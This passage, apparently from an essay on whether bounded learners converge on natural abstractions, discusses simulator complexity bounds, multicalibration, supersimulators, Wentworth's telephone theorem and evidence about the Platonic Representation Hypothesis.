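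They put the simulator's complexity at about $2^{3\ell}/\varepsilon^2$ times that of a test, but the proof contained an error. Skorski (2015), in *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers*, explains that the proof treated a quantity as constant when it depends on $x$ and is hard to compute. Correcting the error raised the factor to $2^{4\ell}/\varepsilon^4$, which Skorski reduced to $2^{2\ell}/\varepsilon^4$. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced it to about $2^\ell/\varepsilon^2$ and proved that this is nearly optimal for simulators that use the tests only as black boxes, under a mild further restriction.

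With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and ignoring smaller factors, imitating a 10-bit latent takes about ten million times as much computation as a test, and imitating a 20-bit latent takes about ten billion times as much. For a 128-bit seed, the factor is about $3 \times 10^{42}$.

The variable $A$ can be any short latent, including a natural latent that no fast program computes. A bounded observer can replace it with an imitation without losing anything the tests could detect, but the imitation may not be a natural latent. For example, if two ciphertexts hide the same bit, a coin flip is a good imitation of that bit for an observer without the key. Two observers who each see one ciphertext and flip their own coin will agree only half the time, so the imitation lacks the redundancy that a natural latent requires.

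### Multicalibration

Recent work connects the lemma to fairness in prediction. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 90 per cent chance of rain on 100 winter days and 10 per cent on another 100, and it rains on 70 of the first hundred and 30 of the second. The average forecast for winter is right, but the individual forecasts are overconfident. *Multiaccuracy* requires only that the average forecast be right in every group from a chosen collection. *Multicalibration* requires it to be right among the days in each group that received the same forecast, and this forecaster fails that test.

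Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that multiaccuracy is exactly the condition in the regularity lemma. Multicalibration, a stronger condition, divides the inputs into about $1/\varepsilon$ classes, and within each class that isn't too small, no test can reliably distinguish the outcome from the flip of a coin with a fixed bias.

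That resembles mediation, since the class appears to contain everything the input can reveal about the outcome. Hu and Vadhan prove a version for outcomes $Y$ of $\ell$ bits, where $\ell$ is at most a constant multiple of $\log n$. An efficient program computes from $X$ a table $s(X)$ of probabilities for the $2^\ell$ possible outcomes. Even a test given both $X$ and the table can't distinguish the real $Y$ from one drawn from the table. The complexity is polynomial in $n$ and $2^\ell$, whereas full multicalibration can require complexity doubly exponential in $\ell$.

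In terms of natural latents, $X$ is $X_1$ and $Y$ is $X_2$. The table is then a latent that mediates up to fast tests, and Bob can easily sample $X_2$ from it. By the translation argument with the two parts exchanged, the table must contain every concept Alice can compute quickly from both parts, up to the same errors. Hu and Vadhan don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem.

For example, let $X_1$ be a photograph and $X_2$ one of 1,024 possible captions. Suppose Alice has one fast rule for recognising animals in photographs and another for captions. If Bob's table passes her check, captions drawn from it will mention an animal when the photograph shows one, apart from a small share of errors. This holds even if Bob has never represented "animal" as a separate concept. If the captions were 1,000 bits long, the computation required would be prohibitive and the theorem would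 guarantee nothing useful.

### Different budgets and the cost of learning

The class of tests has to be fixed before anyone builds the imitation, which is usually somewhat larger than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable when the imitation's size is chosen in advance. For every circuit size $s$ that is at least $n$, there is a function $g$ such that a test only polynomially larger in $n$ can tell each imitation of size $s$ from $g$ by a wide margin. A latent that passes one observer's tests may therefore fail a test by an observer with a slightly larger computational budget.

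The imitation's size can instead depend on $g$. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that every function $g$ then has an imitation of some size $s$ that even tests of size $s^{100}$ distinguish from $g$ with an advantage of at most 0.1. The proof enlarges the imitation whenever a much larger test can distinguish it from $g$. Each enlargement improves the imitation by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number can occur. Between enlargements, an observer with a much larger budget would find almost nothing new. However, the only general bound on the size is $n^{10^{300}}$. A later paper, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), incorporates these results.

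Dwork and Tankala also describe a related result that, for all but a bounded number of "unlucky" sizes, the neural network of that size with the smallest squared error is automatically multicalibrated. This would be encouraging for convergence if training reliably found that network, but it may not. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning a good imitation from samples can be computationally hard even when the function itself is easy to compute. The existence theorems don't address this problem, and neither do the definitions of V-information and epiplexity.

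### Are ordinary environments cryptographic?

People who expect minds to share concepts can reply that the structure of ordinary environments isn't encrypted. Temperature meets both of the added conditions. Estimating it from any sizeable region takes little computation, and a model given the temperature of an ideal gas can generate a realistic region by drawing each molecule's position and velocity independently.

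This reply works for temperature, but such examples don't show how common the hard cases are. Most concepts people can name are ones they could compute, so familiar concepts would look easy however much hidden structure the world contained. Simple patterns such as planted cliques can also be hard to find even when no cipher is involved, but nobody has shown that much of nature resembles such problems.

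Wentworth recognised early in his programme that finding abstractions could take a lot of computation. Erik and colleagues quote his example of a chair made of many small patches of wood, where writing out how the patches depend on one another would take space exponential in their number. Part of his answer was the "telephone theorem", which states that each piece of information passed along a chain of variables is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Conserved information is carried by quantities that are equal in two parts of the system. Wentworth argued that finding such quantities means solving equations, which is usually easier than adding up probabilities over enormous spaces.

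Erik and colleagues think the theorem is much narrower than this suggests. Solving the equations isn't always easier either, since for two encryptions of one message it would require breaking the cipher.

### Limited computation as a reason to abstract

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that abstractions come from the constraints on a mind more than from the world. Its example is a game on a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, where a player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the score depended on the rim and the middle instead, the short program would use those concepts.

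A commenter who defends natural abstractions accepts that a system could do without them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but says this would take exponentially more computation. On this view, a system that reasons correctly with little computation has to use natural abstractions, and weaker minds use a subset of the ones that stronger minds use. Limited computation would then favor convergence on the same abstractions.

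The argument explains why bounded learners need some abstractions, but not why learners with different amounts of computation need the same ones. If Finzi and colleagues are right about why their looped networks overtook the others on rule 54, a learner with more computation may discard a weaker learner's concepts rather than add to them. Erik and colleagues point out that no theorem yet shows that systems under selection pressure will converge on the same abstractions.

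In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth defends studying ideal agents as a limiting case that real agents approach. This works well when a little more computation brings a learner a little closer to the ideal. With a secure cipher, extra computation brings almost no progress until there is enough to break the cipher, so every feasible learner would be about equally far from the ideal reasoner, no matter how closely they agreed with one another.

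### Do networks of different sizes agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) as evidence that modern neural networks largely converge. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. One of their main measures was neighbour overlap, the fraction of an item's nearest neighbours in one network's representation that are also its nearest neighbours in another's. The overlap between vision and language models rose with capability but reached only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement.

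*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes narrowing the claim to an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the evidence in *From Plato to Aristotle*. After the similarity scores are calibrated, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but the growth largely disappears for centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Similarly, two maps could agree on which towns are next to each other but not on the distances across the country.

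*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates the relations between items from the distances between them, and finds more convergence in the relations. The same pattern appears in models of video and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Some older results are evidence against convergence. Erik and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups arrived at different representations, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

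The growth in neighbour overlap is some evidence against the view that each increase in budget brings a new set of concepts, at least for the networks and data tested. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are natural latents, because the networks were also trained by similar methods and on much of the same material, which people selected and recorded. Bounded learners can also agree because the same structure is hidden from all of them.

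Neighbour overlap also does not measure translation. An experiment closer to the sampling argument would have one network generate an image from its internal representation of a scene and another network classify that image. Researchers could then check the classification against a caption written for the original scene.
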